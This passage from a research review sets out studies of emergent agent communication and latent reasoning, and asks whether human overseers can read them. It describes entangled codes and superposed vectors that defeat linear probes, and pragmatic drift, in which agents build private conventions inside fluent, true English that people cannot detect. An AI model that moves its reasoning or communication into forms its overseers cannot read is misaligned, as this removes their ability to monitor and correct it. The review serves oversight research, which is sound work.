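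After training, the messages formed clusters that matched the instructions. Without access to the instructions, a standard clustering algorithm recovered them almost perfectly in seven of eight settings, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the eighth it scored 0.54. Receivers also treated the clusters as units. In the easiest setting, they found the right object 63.4 percent of the time when given the average of ten messages from one cluster, which no sender had ever produced, compared with 63.8 percent for real messages. As a message moved gradually from one cluster to another, receivers' interpretation of it changed fairly abruptly.

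Such a code would help an overseer, who would have only ten clusters to interpret. But the game may have made clusters likely, because the sender had to use two numbers to communicate ten separate things, with nothing between "largest" and "darkest". Content that varies smoothly, such as a distance or a degree of confidence, gives a sender less reason to form clusters. Separate meanings don't always produce clusters either. Without noise, Foerster and colleagues' agents kept their values near the centre, even though they needed to communicate only "on" and "off".

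### Discrete channels and surplus information

A discrete channel also affects how much the sender puts into a message. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, gave a sender a random 8-bit number. The receiver saw $k$ of the eight bits and had to output the whole number after receiving one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The sender could therefore transmit all eight bits or only the $8-k$ bits that the receiver lacked. In terms of entropy, the average information in a message, any successful code satisfies

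$$8-k \;\le\; H(m) \;\le\; 8.$$

Both ends of this range earn the full reward, but the entropy of the messages stayed close to the minimum for every $k$ from 0 to 7 with three training methods. If it started too high, it fell during training. The results cover only pairs that learned the game, which happened in about one run in five with REINFORCE and in more than half with the other methods.

The exception was $k = 8$, where the receiver already had the whole number. The messages then carried a good deal of information, but shuffling them barely changed the receiver's answers. The pressure to be brief evidently came from having to coordinate with a receiver that was using the message.

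Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents with the Gumbel-softmax, in which lower temperatures bring messages closer to pure symbols. Lower temperatures consistently reduced the surplus information in the messages. They then tested how well a channel could carry arbitrary detail by having agents classify pictures of two digits after shuffling all the training labels, so the agents could succeed only by memorising each picture. With an ordinary continuous connection in place of the channel, the networks memorised almost everything within 150 passes through the data. At a temperature of 10 the agents reached 80 percent accuracy after 200 passes, and at a temperature of 1 they stayed well below 20 percent.

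A code that carries only what the task requires gives an overseer less to interpret, and most of its content is likely to matter to the receiver. A vector in a continuous channel can also carry details that don't affect the answer. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that latent reasoning vectors may encode noise and spurious correlations alongside useful computation.

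### What agents lose by using symbols

If discrete messages worked as well as vectors, developers could require them. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of message in three cooperative tasks. A continuous message was a list of real numbers. A bit-string was a list of zeros and ones, so 32 positions allowed about four billion messages. A one-hot message was a list of zeros with a single 1, so 32 positions allowed only 32 messages.

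In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' lever game, agents scored highest with continuous messages. Bit-strings worked better as they got longer, and 32-bit strings did best among the discrete messages. In a hunting game, four predators on a 7 × 7 grid could not see each other. They earned 10 points for catching prey together and lost half a point for trying alone. Continuous messages and 32-bit strings tied for the best score. When two-legged robots had to carry a package together, one-hot messages did about as well as continuous ones, while bit-strings did worse and got worse as they got longer. The results are averages over five training runs.

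Li and colleagues also tested whether a person could use the agents' code. They restricted the predators to 4-bit strings, which allow 16 messages, and drew a map of the situations in which agents had sent each one. A person then used the map to choose messages for one predator. The team scored somewhat lower than when the agent chose its own messages, but higher than when the messages were random. Only 20 games had a human sender, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

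Discrete messages can thus perform nearly as well as continuous ones, but those that matched them in the hunting game came from a set of four billion, too many for anyone to map. A person could take part when there were only 16 possible messages. Discrete messages help an overseer mainly when the vocabulary is small or already familiar, as with written language.

### Several paths in one thought

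Hao and colleagues suggested that one latent thought in a language model can hold several alternatives at once, which researchers call superposition. The agent studies did not consider this possibility. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how it could happen.

Their task is a map of one-way connections between points. The model receives the map, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to decide which destination it can reach. Each point $v$ has its own vector $\mathbf{u}_v$ of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. Zhu and colleagues proved that a Transformer with two layers can make its latent thought after $c$ steps equal to

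$$\mathbf{t}_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} \mathbf{u}_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of points within $c$ steps of the start and $|V_c|$ is their number. Suppose that the start $r$ leads to $a$ and $b$, and that $a$ leads to $d$. The first latent thought is $(\mathbf{u}_r + \mathbf{u}_a + \mathbf{u}_b)/\sqrt{3}$. In the next step, the model attends to every connection that begins at one of these points, adds the points where those connections end, removes noise and evens out the weights. The result is $(\mathbf{u}_r + \mathbf{u}_a + \mathbf{u}_b + \mathbf{u}_d)/2$. At the end, the model checks which destination is in the sum.

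This takes at most as many steps as the diameter of the map, the longest distance between two connected points. A written chain has to follow one branch and may have to go back. For written chains in a Transformer of fixed depth, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of points. Nobody has shown that a faster written method is impossible, so the size of the advantage is unproven.

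In this construction, an overseer who knew the vectors could read a thought in superposition and list every path under consideration. Multiplying $\mathbf{t}_c$ by a point's vector gives $1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$ if the point is in the set and zero if it is not. This requires the vectors to be perpendicular, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular vectors, far fewer than the tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. Real models therefore have to use vectors that are nearly perpendicular, and the readings become less certain as a thought includes more of them.

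Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on a version of the ProsQA logic puzzles. It solved nearly all of them with latent thoughts, compared with about 75 percent with a written chain. Its latent thoughts were closer to the vectors of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that latent reasoning trained by another method also combines several solution paths to arithmetic problems.

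### The challenge to superposition

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for the effect in three kinds of model and found it only in those trained from scratch. They first tested Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training. At each step, it gives an ordinary model a blend of token vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the blends made almost no difference. When the researchers replaced a blend with its most probable token, the resulting internal vectors had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Most blends already had nearly all their weight on one token. When the weight was more spread out, it was often across prepositions or punctuation marks rather than tokens that would lead to different lines of reasoning.

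In four pretrained language models fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA, the final answer dominated from the first step, before any search could have taken place. Removing all the latent thoughts lowered the score by at most one percentage point, in line with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results. Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5 percent with its latent thoughts and 13.8 percent without them. Its intermediate thoughts gave most weight to the correct next point but kept substantial weight on the alternatives.

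Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace the difference to pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. When they gave Pythia-1B, a pretrained model, equal blends of several random tokens, its uncertainty about which token it was processing collapsed in the last layers. The uncertainty stayed high in a copy with random weights, and snapshots from pretraining show that the collapse developed gradually. Width mattered for the models trained from scratch. A model with two wide layers solved 96.0 percent of the puzzles, while one with twelve narrow layers solved 72.4 percent, though each had about 15 million parameters.

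These results fit Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which also used a small model trained from scratch. So superposition is possible, but pretrained models that later learn to reason in vectors through Coconut show little sign of it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test models that learned continuous thoughts through reinforcement learning. They suggest that the real benefit of vectors may be the freedom to express intermediate results that match no word. That would make oversight harder than superposition would, because an overseer can separate a sum of familiar items into its parts.

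### Language models that exchange hidden states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* returns to vector messages between agents, this time with language models, using a method called Interlat. One model writes a plan for a household task in a simulated environment. A second model has to carry out the task, but instead of the plan's words it receives the first model's last hidden state from each step of writing the plan. A small trained network adapts these vectors for the second model. During training, the second model receives a mix of word vectors and hidden states in varying proportions. Without this mixing, success on seen tasks fell from 70.5 to 33.1 percent, so the second model needed words to learn the vectors, much as Coconut needed written solutions.

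The table gives success rates with a model of 7 billion parameters.

| What the acting model receives | Seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden states | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Eight vectors, after compression training | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| Written plan (model trained on written plans) | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| No plan (model trained without plans) | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4 | 61.9 |

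The advantage of hidden states over a written plan was 3.3 percentage points on seen tasks and 0.5 on unseen ones, which is less than the variation between runs. With a smaller model of half a billion parameters, the advantage was 3.3 points on seen tasks and 6.7 on unseen ones. Hidden states from the wrong task lowered success, which indicates that the receiver used their content.

The researchers trained the sender to compress its message from about 440 vectors to eight by feeding each hidden state back into the model, as Coconut does. This cut the time to produce a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2, but success fell to about the level of a model that had never received a plan.

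Eight vectors can hold far more information than a written plan. Each one has 3,584 numbers at 16 bits, so together they take up about 459,000 bits, while a written plan of 440 tokens can carry at most about 7,600. This compression limits the number of vectors but not the capacity of each one. It also seems to have made the individual vectors less like words. When the researchers converted the first few vectors into probabilities for the next word, the untrained sender's probability increasingly concentrated on one word, while the trained sender's stayed spread over several. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the message preserves parallel lines of reasoning, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because such a spread can also reflect trivial uncertainty about the next word.

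### A prediction for latent thoughts

The agent studies suggest that without the token bottleneck, a model has one less pressure to keep its signals separable. A model reasoning in text must choose from a fixed set of tokens at every step, but a latent thought can be anywhere in the vector space, so two thoughts with different meanings can lie close together as long as later steps can distinguish them. This is an inference from the agent papers' results, since none of them applies its findings to latent reasoning.

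Today's models may show the effect only weakly. If pretraining teaches a model to commit to one token, that tendency can persist after the token bottleneck is removed, and the model's latent thoughts should then be more separable than they need to be given their capacity. The prediction applies most strongly to models trained from scratch to reason in vectors, and to models whose later training is long enough to remove the tendency. There is little direct evidence. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) plots the latent thoughts of one model on a competition problem and finds them in a compact cluster apart from the vectors for ordinary text. This shows that latent thoughts are separate from ordinary text, but not whether thoughts with different meanings are separate from each other.

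Developers could restore some of the pressure by adding noise to each latent thought during training, or by quantisation, which rounds each number to one of a few permitted values. Both limit how much information a single vector can carry. Using fewer vectors probably makes each one carry more. Foerster and colleagues' agents packed more into each signal when they had fewer signals to send, and Interlat's compressed vectors suggest the same effect. A developer who shortens latent reasoning to save time may therefore make each step harder to read.

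The performance lost to noise or quantisation depends on how much of the vectors' capacity a model uses. Engels and colleagues reduced DiffusionGemma's vectors to blends of eight tokens without losing performance. If a model depends on fine differences between vectors, noise will lower its scores, and a developer who chose vectors for their capacity will be reluctant to accept that.

An overseer would still need to translate separable signals. Lan and colleagues could interpret their clusters because they knew the ten instructions, but a language model might have millions of clusters and no list of possible meanings. Clusters would make a translation easier to check, though, because an overseer could collect many examples of the same signal and see whether one interpretation fits them all.

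A direct test would train several copies of a CODI model on arithmetic, each with a different amount of noise added to its latent thoughts, and measure accuracy and how often a decoder recovers the intermediate steps. If recovery improves while accuracy holds, the missing pressure was part of the problem, and noise can replace it without making the model less accurate. If accuracy falls before recovery improves, the model was relying on small differences that the noise erased. If recovery stays the same at every noise level, the prediction is wrong and something else makes latent thoughts hard to read.

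## Compositionality and why success does not guarantee it

Suppose agents describe objects with 100 possible colours and 100 possible shapes, which makes 10,000 combinations. If one symbol always gives the colour and another always gives the shape, an overseer can read every message with a dictionary of 200 entries, including messages about combinations the agents have never described. If the messages follow no pattern, the dictionary needs 10,000 entries, and learning one doesn't help with the others.

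A code is compositional if the meaning of each message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) point out that this standard definition is too general to be useful for agents' codes, because even very opaque codes satisfy it. They prefer a stricter version, in which each symbol refers to one element of the input, whatever other symbols appear with it.

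Compositionality differs from generalisation, which is success on combinations that did not occur in training. Agents that trained on blue triangles and red circles generalise if they can also communicate about blue circles. Compositionality also differs from readability. With a list of meanings, a person can read a code of four messages even if it has no structure. A perfectly regular code has fewer meanings to work out than an unstructured code of the same size, but a person still cannot read it without knowing what its symbols stand for.

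### Two codes for four objects

The red and blue circles and squares from the signalling game are enough to show what difference a code's structure makes. Here are two of the 24 codes that give each object its own message.

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ab |
| Blue square | bb | ba |

In code A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In code B, the first symbol gives the shape, and the object is red if the two symbols match and blue if they differ, so neither symbol gives the colour on its own. Agents that have learned either code win every round.

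Suppose an overseer tries to read the colour from the messages with a linear probe, a small model that adds up a weighted score for each symbol and compares the total with a threshold. The probe can get the colour of all four objects right in code A, but at most three in code B. If we draw code B's four messages as the corners of a square, the red objects are at two opposite corners and the blue objects at the other two, so no straight line separates red from blue. Code B's messages still contain the colour, and the receiver uses it, but the overseer would need a more flexible probe to extract it.

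The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among the messages that express them. For objects $x_i$ with messages $m_i$, it is

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(d_X(x_i,x_j),\; d_M(m_i,m_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

Here $d_X$ can be the number of attributes in which two objects differ, and $d_M$ is usually the edit distance, which is the smallest number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one message into the other. Researchers generally correlate the ranks of the distances rather than the distances themselves. The four objects form six pairs.

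| Pair | Distance between objects | Distance in code A | Distance in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In code A the two sets of distances are identical, so the topographic similarity is 1. In code B it is −0.5, because the objects that differ most have similar messages.

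Topographic similarity doesn't show which symbol does what. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, therefore introduced positional disentanglement, which measures how far each position in a message is about a single attribute:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

$L$ is the length of the message and $s_j$ is the symbol at position $j$. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits the symbol reveals about an attribute. The symbol reveals the most about attribute $a_1^j$ and the second most about $a_2^j$. Dividing by the symbol's entropy $H$ puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Both positions in code A score 1. In code B, the first position scores 1 and the second scores 0, because the second symbol on its own reveals nothing about colour or shape, so the code's average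 is 0.5.

Both measures depend on which attributes we choose. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases In The Emergence* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) shows this with almost the same two codes. Suppose we describe each object by its shape and by an odd category that groups the red circle with the blue square and the red square with the blue circle. Code B is then perfectly compositional, because its second symbol names the odd category. If all four objects are equally common, nothing in the data makes colour a more natural attribute than the odd category. Kuciński and colleagues conclude that a code with the structure we want can emerge reliably only if something else favours it, such as the design of the network or the reward.

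### Codebooks and dialogues

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur et al., 2017) shows how much agents may need to be restricted before they use a structured code. One agent, the answerer, saw an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or solid. The other agent, the questioner, could not see the object but had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and the answerer didn't know which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The researchers trained the agents on 80 percent of the 64 objects and tested them on the rest.

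| Questioner's vocabulary | Answerer's vocabulary | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right for new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4 |

The agents got every training object right in all three settings. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a codebook in which each object had its own pairs of symbols, so a new object had no entry. With 12 symbols, the agents had exactly enough for one per attribute value but didn't use them that way, and the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. A structured code appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory. The questioner then used one symbol to ask for shape, another for colour and a third for style, and one particular answer to the colour question always meant blue.

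*Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) calls this last setting extreme because someone has to know the minimum number of symbols in advance and the answerer must not remember its previous message. Latent reasoning is at the opposite extreme, since its channel is far wider and the model has access to every earlier latent thought.

Compositional codes are also rare among the codes that would work. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for counting them. A third of the unambiguous codes for the four objects are compositional, but with eight colours, eight shapes and 64 messages, only about 3 billion out of roughly 10<sup>89</sup> are. Training doesn't pick codes at random, but it is unlikely to arrive at a compositional one unless something favours structure.

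### Generalisation without structure

In Kottur and colleagues' experiment, the structured code also worked best for new objects. Lazaridou and Baroni note that researchers commonly saw compositionality as a precondition for generalising at scale. If that view were right, an overseer could treat good performance on new problems as a sign that a model's internal code is regular.

Chaabouni and colleagues tested this idea with a reconstruction game. The objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 possible values each, and the agents trained on 90 percent of the combinations. The agents generalised almost perfectly when there were enough possible objects. The variety of combinations mattered as well as the amount of data. When the researchers drew 10,000 objects from each of three larger sets, accuracy on new objects was 92.7 percent with 100 values per attribute, 66.7 percent with 140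 and 22.8 percent with 200.

However, a code's structure did not predict whether it would generalise. The researchers varied the objects, the message length and the vocabulary, and in 137 of 141 settings none of their three measures of compositionality correlated significantly with accuracy on new objects. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most settings had only ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass their significance threshold. Better evidence comes from a setting with many successful runs, in which objects had two attributes with 100 values each and messages had three symbols. Among the codes that were more than 98 percent accurate on new objects, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

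The researchers analyzed two of these codes, both more than 99 percent accurate on new objects. They kept one symbol of each message and shuffled the others among the messages to see what the receiver could still work out. In the first code, which had a positional disentanglement of 0.70, the receiver identified the first attribute 89 percent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68 percent of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol mostly resolved cases that the other two left ambiguous. In the second code, which scored 0.05, the receiver identified each attribute at most 8 percent of the time from any single symbol, and shuffling any one symbol cut its accuracy on the whole object to 8 percent or less.

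An overseer could compile a rough dictionary for the first of these codes. In the second, the overseer would need all three symbols together to read the attributes, much as reading colour in code B requires the pair. The overseer could not tell which code the agents were using from their scores alone.

Inferring generalization from compositional structure is safer than the reverse, though not with every measure of structure. Of the codes with a positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 percent were more than 80 percent accurate on new objects. Only 11 percent of the codes with a topographic similarity above 0.5 were that accurate.

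A structured code can also fail to generalise. Kuciński and colleagues trained agents on four shapes in four colours but left out four of the sixteen combinations. The agents developed a structured code for the other twelve, but their messages about the missing four did not follow it. A dictionary that works on familiar cases can therefore fail on new ones, which are often the cases an overseer most wants to understand.

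### When an entangled code is the better one

Kharitonov and Baroni went a step further and asked whether structure is an advantage at all. They wrote the codes by hand and trained only the receivers. Each object was a pair of whole numbers, $i_1$ and $i_2$, with 31 possible values each. The structured code stated the two numbers. The entangled code stated their difference and their sum,

$$m_1 = i_1 - i_2, \qquad m_2 = i_1 + i_2 \pmod{31},$$

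where "mod 31" means that the count starts again after 31 values. The second symbol of code B works in the same way with two values instead of 31.

When receivers had to output the original numbers, they learned the structured code in about 5 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the entangled code, and got 97 percent of new pairs right, compared with 8 percent. When they had to output the difference and the sum, the results were nearly reversed. They learned the entangled code in about 5 passes and got 97 percent of new pairs right, while the structured code took 20 passes and reached 6 percent. In a third task, which suited neither code, receivers got no new pairs right with either.

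The best code depends on what the receiver has to do next. In latent reasoning, the receiver is the next step of the computation, and the quantity that helps it most may not appear in any written solution. For example, the written solution for Carmen's puzzles adds 30 minutes for three crosswords to 40 minutes for eight sudokus. A model could instead count each crossword as two sudokus, because it takes twice as long, and multiply the total of 2 × 3 + 8 = 14 sudokus by 5 minutes. An overseer who searched the model's latent thoughts for 30 and 40 would find neither, even though the model had reasoned correctly.

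Some kinds of entanglement are harmless. In another experiment, Kharitonov and Baroni had a sender describe points on a plane, using either their ordinary coordinates or coordinates on axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each symbol of the second code mixes information about both ordinary coordinates, but receivers learned the two codes equally well because the last layer of a network can easily undo a rotation. A linear probe can too, so it will still find what a model's latent thoughts contain if they differ from a tidy code only by a rotation. It will fail if the thoughts encode information the way code B encodes colour.

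Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that interest in compositionality may come from a human-centred bias, and that researchers should aim directly for codes that agents learn quickly and that generalise well. That is reasonable advice for building capable agents, but an overseer has to read the code, and so has good reason to care about structure even if the agents don't need it.

### Networks large enough to memorise

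The size of a network affects whether it needs structure, because a structured code takes less memory than a codebook but requires longer messages. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with five shapes and five colours. A codebook needs 25 entries, one for each combination, and its messages can be as short as 5 bits. A structured code needs only 10 entries, but its messages take 6 bits, three for the shape and three for the colour.

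In their experiments, a sender had to communicate six properties with ten values each, a million combinations, in a message of 19 to 25 bits. Twenty bits are enough to number a million combinations, but a code that describes each property separately needs four bits per property, or 24 in total. Small networks succeeded only when the message was long enough for such a code. Larger networks could succeed with fewer bits, so their codes did not describe every property separately.

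Resnick and colleagues expected that networks above a certain size would memorise the training examples and lose all structure. They tested networks of up to about 1.5 million parameters and found no such limit. The one exception was a network with 971,400 parameters that did memorise, getting every training example right and every validation example wrong. They suspect that the large number of examples almost forced the networks to generalise.

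Language models have billions of parameters and wide vectors, so a shortage of memory or bandwidth is unlikely to force structure on their latent thoughts. The experiments show that large networks can succeed without structure, not that they avoid it.

### Noise and new learners

Some training conditions, such as noise, do favour structure. In both code A and code B, the message for a red circle is *aa*. If noise changes one of the two symbols, a receiver using code A reads either *ab* (red square) or *ba* (blue circle), and gets one attribute wrong either way. A receiver using code B gets one attribute wrong if it reads *ab* (blue circle), but both wrong if it reads *ba* (blue square). If agents earn partial credit for each correct attribute, they lose less on average with code A.

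Kuciński and colleagues proved that this holds generally when each attribute has one symbol and the noise isn't too strong. Under those conditions, compositional codes do best among codes that give each object its own message. In an experiment with pictures of coloured shapes, topographic similarity averaged 0.79 over 100 runs without noise and rose to 0.87 when each symbol had a 10 percent chance of being changed by noise. Topographic similarity fell again at higher noise levels, and accuracy fell as noise increased. They warn that under other conditions noise might favour non-compositional error-correcting codes.

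The similarity was high even without noise, because the receiver had separate outputs for colour and shape. To test how much this mattered, the researchers randomly regrouped the sixteen combinations into two new sets of labels that mixed colour with shape, and trained the receiver to output those. The agents' codes became compositional for the new labels and lost their structure for colour and shape. The training target determined which categories the code was built from, and these could be categories no person would use.

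The need to teach a code to new receivers also favours structure. In Chaabouni and colleagues' study, new receivers learned structured codes faster. Positional disentanglement had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed when the new receiver had the same design as the old one, but only 0.35 when the design was different.

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, turned this into a training method. A sender described 32 objects to a receiver, which picked the target from five candidates. In one version, a new receiver with random weights replaced the previous one every 6,000 training steps, for 50 receivers in all. In the other, the sender kept the same receiver for all 300,000 steps. Both versions ended with a success rate of about 97 percent. With new receivers, topographic similarity rose during training to an average of 0.59. With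 a single receiver, it fell to 0.51, and the code became harder to teach. The difference is modest, but each figure is an average over 1,000 runs.

Ren and colleagues replaced both agents. At the start of each generation, a new sender briefly studied its predecessor's messages, a new receiver practised with the new sender, and then the two played for reward. The agents trained on 56 of 64 objects. Pairs trained this way were right about the eight unseen objects 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for a pair that was never replaced. Both scored 98.6 percent in training.

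The method depends on a brief study period. A new sender learns regular patterns faster than exceptions, so if it stops studying early, its code is more regular than the one it studied. After 80 generations, topographic similarity was 0.20 when senders studied for 100 rounds, too few to learn much. It was about 0.94 for 2,000 rounds and 0.84 for 8,000, enough to learn the exceptions as well. The input format also matters. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) reports that a similar method produced structured codes for two of three input formats and failed for the third.

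Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and success on unseen objects, while Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation. The number of objects may explain the difference. Chaabouni and colleagues saw codes generalise only when there were at least 625 possible objects. With 64 objects, as in Ren and colleagues' experiment, agents may have too few examples to generalise without a regular code. Ren and colleagues also varied how long agents studied their predecessors' messages, which could have raised or lowered structure and generalisation together. A language model trains on an enormous variety of inputs, so its situation is closer to that of the agents that generalised without structure.

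### Larger populations and self-play

Some lessons from earlier studies did not hold in larger experiments. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) increased the size of the dataset, the difficulty of the task and the number of agents. They found that topographic similarity did not correlate with generalisation on natural photographs, and turned to other measures, such as how easily new agents learn a code.

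Adding more agents, so that each sender has to be understood by many receivers, has had mixed results in producing structure. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), a review, notes that the large-scale study found no systematic benefit of population size for generalisation or ease of learning. It also describes experiments in which larger populations developed more structure only if the agents learned at different speeds. *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication* likewise mentions several negative results. In earlier work, Li and Bowling found that topographic similarity stayed at around 0.56 when they replaced ten receivers one at a time, but rose to 0.59 when they replaced all ten at once. The gain seems to come from having to start again with receivers that know nothing.

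*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that both send and receive messages. Two agents moved around a grid of 25 squares with two items on it. Each agent could see the value of only one item, and the agents had to pick up the more valuable item together. At every step, each agent could send one of four symbols. Agents that trained only with each other succeeded 98.7 percent of the time. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5 percent, because each agent had learned to understand its partner's code but not its own.

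Training in groups of three solved most of this problem, and so did letting agents sometimes train with copies of themselves. Topographic similarity generally increased with group size and then levelled off, but the highest score came from pairs of agents that also trained with their own copies. The researchers caution that a code developed in pairs might work with one fixed partner and fail with others.

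A latent reasoning model, which reads its own vectors, resembles an agent playing with its own copy, and in this last result such training was associated with more structure. But each of these agents also had to communicate with a partner that had different weights, and a latent reasoning model has no such partner. A useful control would be to train an agent only with copies of itself.

### Whether latent thoughts will have structure

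None of these agent studies discusses language models that reason in vectors, so predictions about those models are inferences from the studies' results. The best-supported prediction is that good performance on new problems is no evidence of a readable internal code. If a latent reasoning model solves unfamiliar problems, its later steps can evidently use what the earlier ones produced, but the model may not represent an intermediate result, such as 30, the same way each time. Researchers could test this by training a decoder on the latent thoughts from some types of problem and applying it to others. If the decoder fails on types that the model solves easily, the model is generalising without a regular code, or with one that the decoder can't read.

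A second, less well supported prediction is that latent thoughts will lack some of the pressure towards structure, because a model that reads its own vectors never has to teach them to a new learner. It is in a similar position to Li and Bowling's sender with a single receiver, whose code became less structured over time. Developers could add this pressure by adapting Ren and colleagues' method, so that a new copy of the model briefly learns from its predecessor's latent thoughts before training on the task.

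Ease of teaching could also serve as a measure of compositionality. Topographic similarity requires a list of meanings and the distances between them, which nobody has for a language model's reasoning. It is simpler to freeze the model, give its latent thoughts to a new network and record how quickly that network learns to continue the reasoning. However, the network might learn fast only because the vectors contain the final answer, and Chaabouni and colleagues' results suggest that the measure is less reliable when the learner has a different design.

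The main argument against both predictions is that language models have already learned from human text before they reason in vectors. Kuciński and colleagues proved that compositional structure doesn't arise from the agents' training data alone, and training on human text could supply what is missing. Learning to predict sentences about red circles and blue squares encourages a model to represent colour and shape separately, because the words for them occur in so many combinations. The model's latent thoughts are built from hidden states that were first used to predict those words. If they keep that structure, the agents' entangled codes may reveal little about pretrained models.

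This argument is plausible for current models and fits the finding that researchers could recover the expected solution steps from the latent thoughts behind most correct arithmetic answers. But it only shows how the structure starts out. In Kuciński and colleagues' experiment with regrouped labels, the agents' codes followed whatever categories the training target used. Human text and written solutions provide human categories, whereas a reward for correct final answers doesn't favour any particular ones. If developers train latent reasoning for a long time on such rewards, its structure could break down into entangled codes, or it could stay regular but use categories like the odd one in code B. In the second case, measures based on human attributes would indicate that the structure had disappeared, but a new network would still learn the code quickly. Tracking both those measures and how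 quickly new networks learn the code during training would show which change was happening.

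## Drift away from human language during training

The agents in most of these games invented their own code. Language models learn human language before their reward training begins, so agents that learned English first are a closer comparison. When such agents are trained to succeed at a task, their messages tend to move away from human usage, which researchers call language drift. The reward depends on what the receiver does, and a receiver that is still learning can adapt to unusual messages. The agents keep using English only where the task requires it or another part of the training preserves it.

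### Three forms of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three forms of drift in a game with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The sender described one of two scenes, and the receiver had to pick the right one. Most of the senders had first learned to write captions from human examples.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, after reward training with no protection against drift, one sender began a message with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Semantic drift is a change in what words mean, as when another sender wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground.

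Pragmatic drift happens when agents develop private conventions in text that is fluent and true. In one round the sender wrote "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the trained receiver picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents might have come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture.

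A human reader notices structural drift at once. Someone who can see the scene can easily catch semantic drift, but it misleads a reader who has only the message. Readers are most likely to miss pragmatic drift, because nothing in the message is wrong. Even someone who saw both scenes would notice at most that the sentence was unhelpful.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur on its own. They had a sender choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was correct English and true. They then let reward training adjust more and more of the agents' networks.

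| Networks that reward training adjusted | Trained receiver correct (%) | Human correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's caption chooser | 88 | 92 |
| Caption chooser and sender's vision network | 92 | 90 |
| Caption chooser and both agents' vision networks | 96 | 88 |

The human score fell by only four points, and most of the change came from the agents' improvement. But the agents went from doing worse than people to doing better with the same kind of sentence. They were evidently getting something from it that people were not, and no check of grammar or truth could have detected this.

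### The negotiating agents of 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The researchers gave each agent its own point values for the items but not its partner's. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people and then practised bargaining for points.

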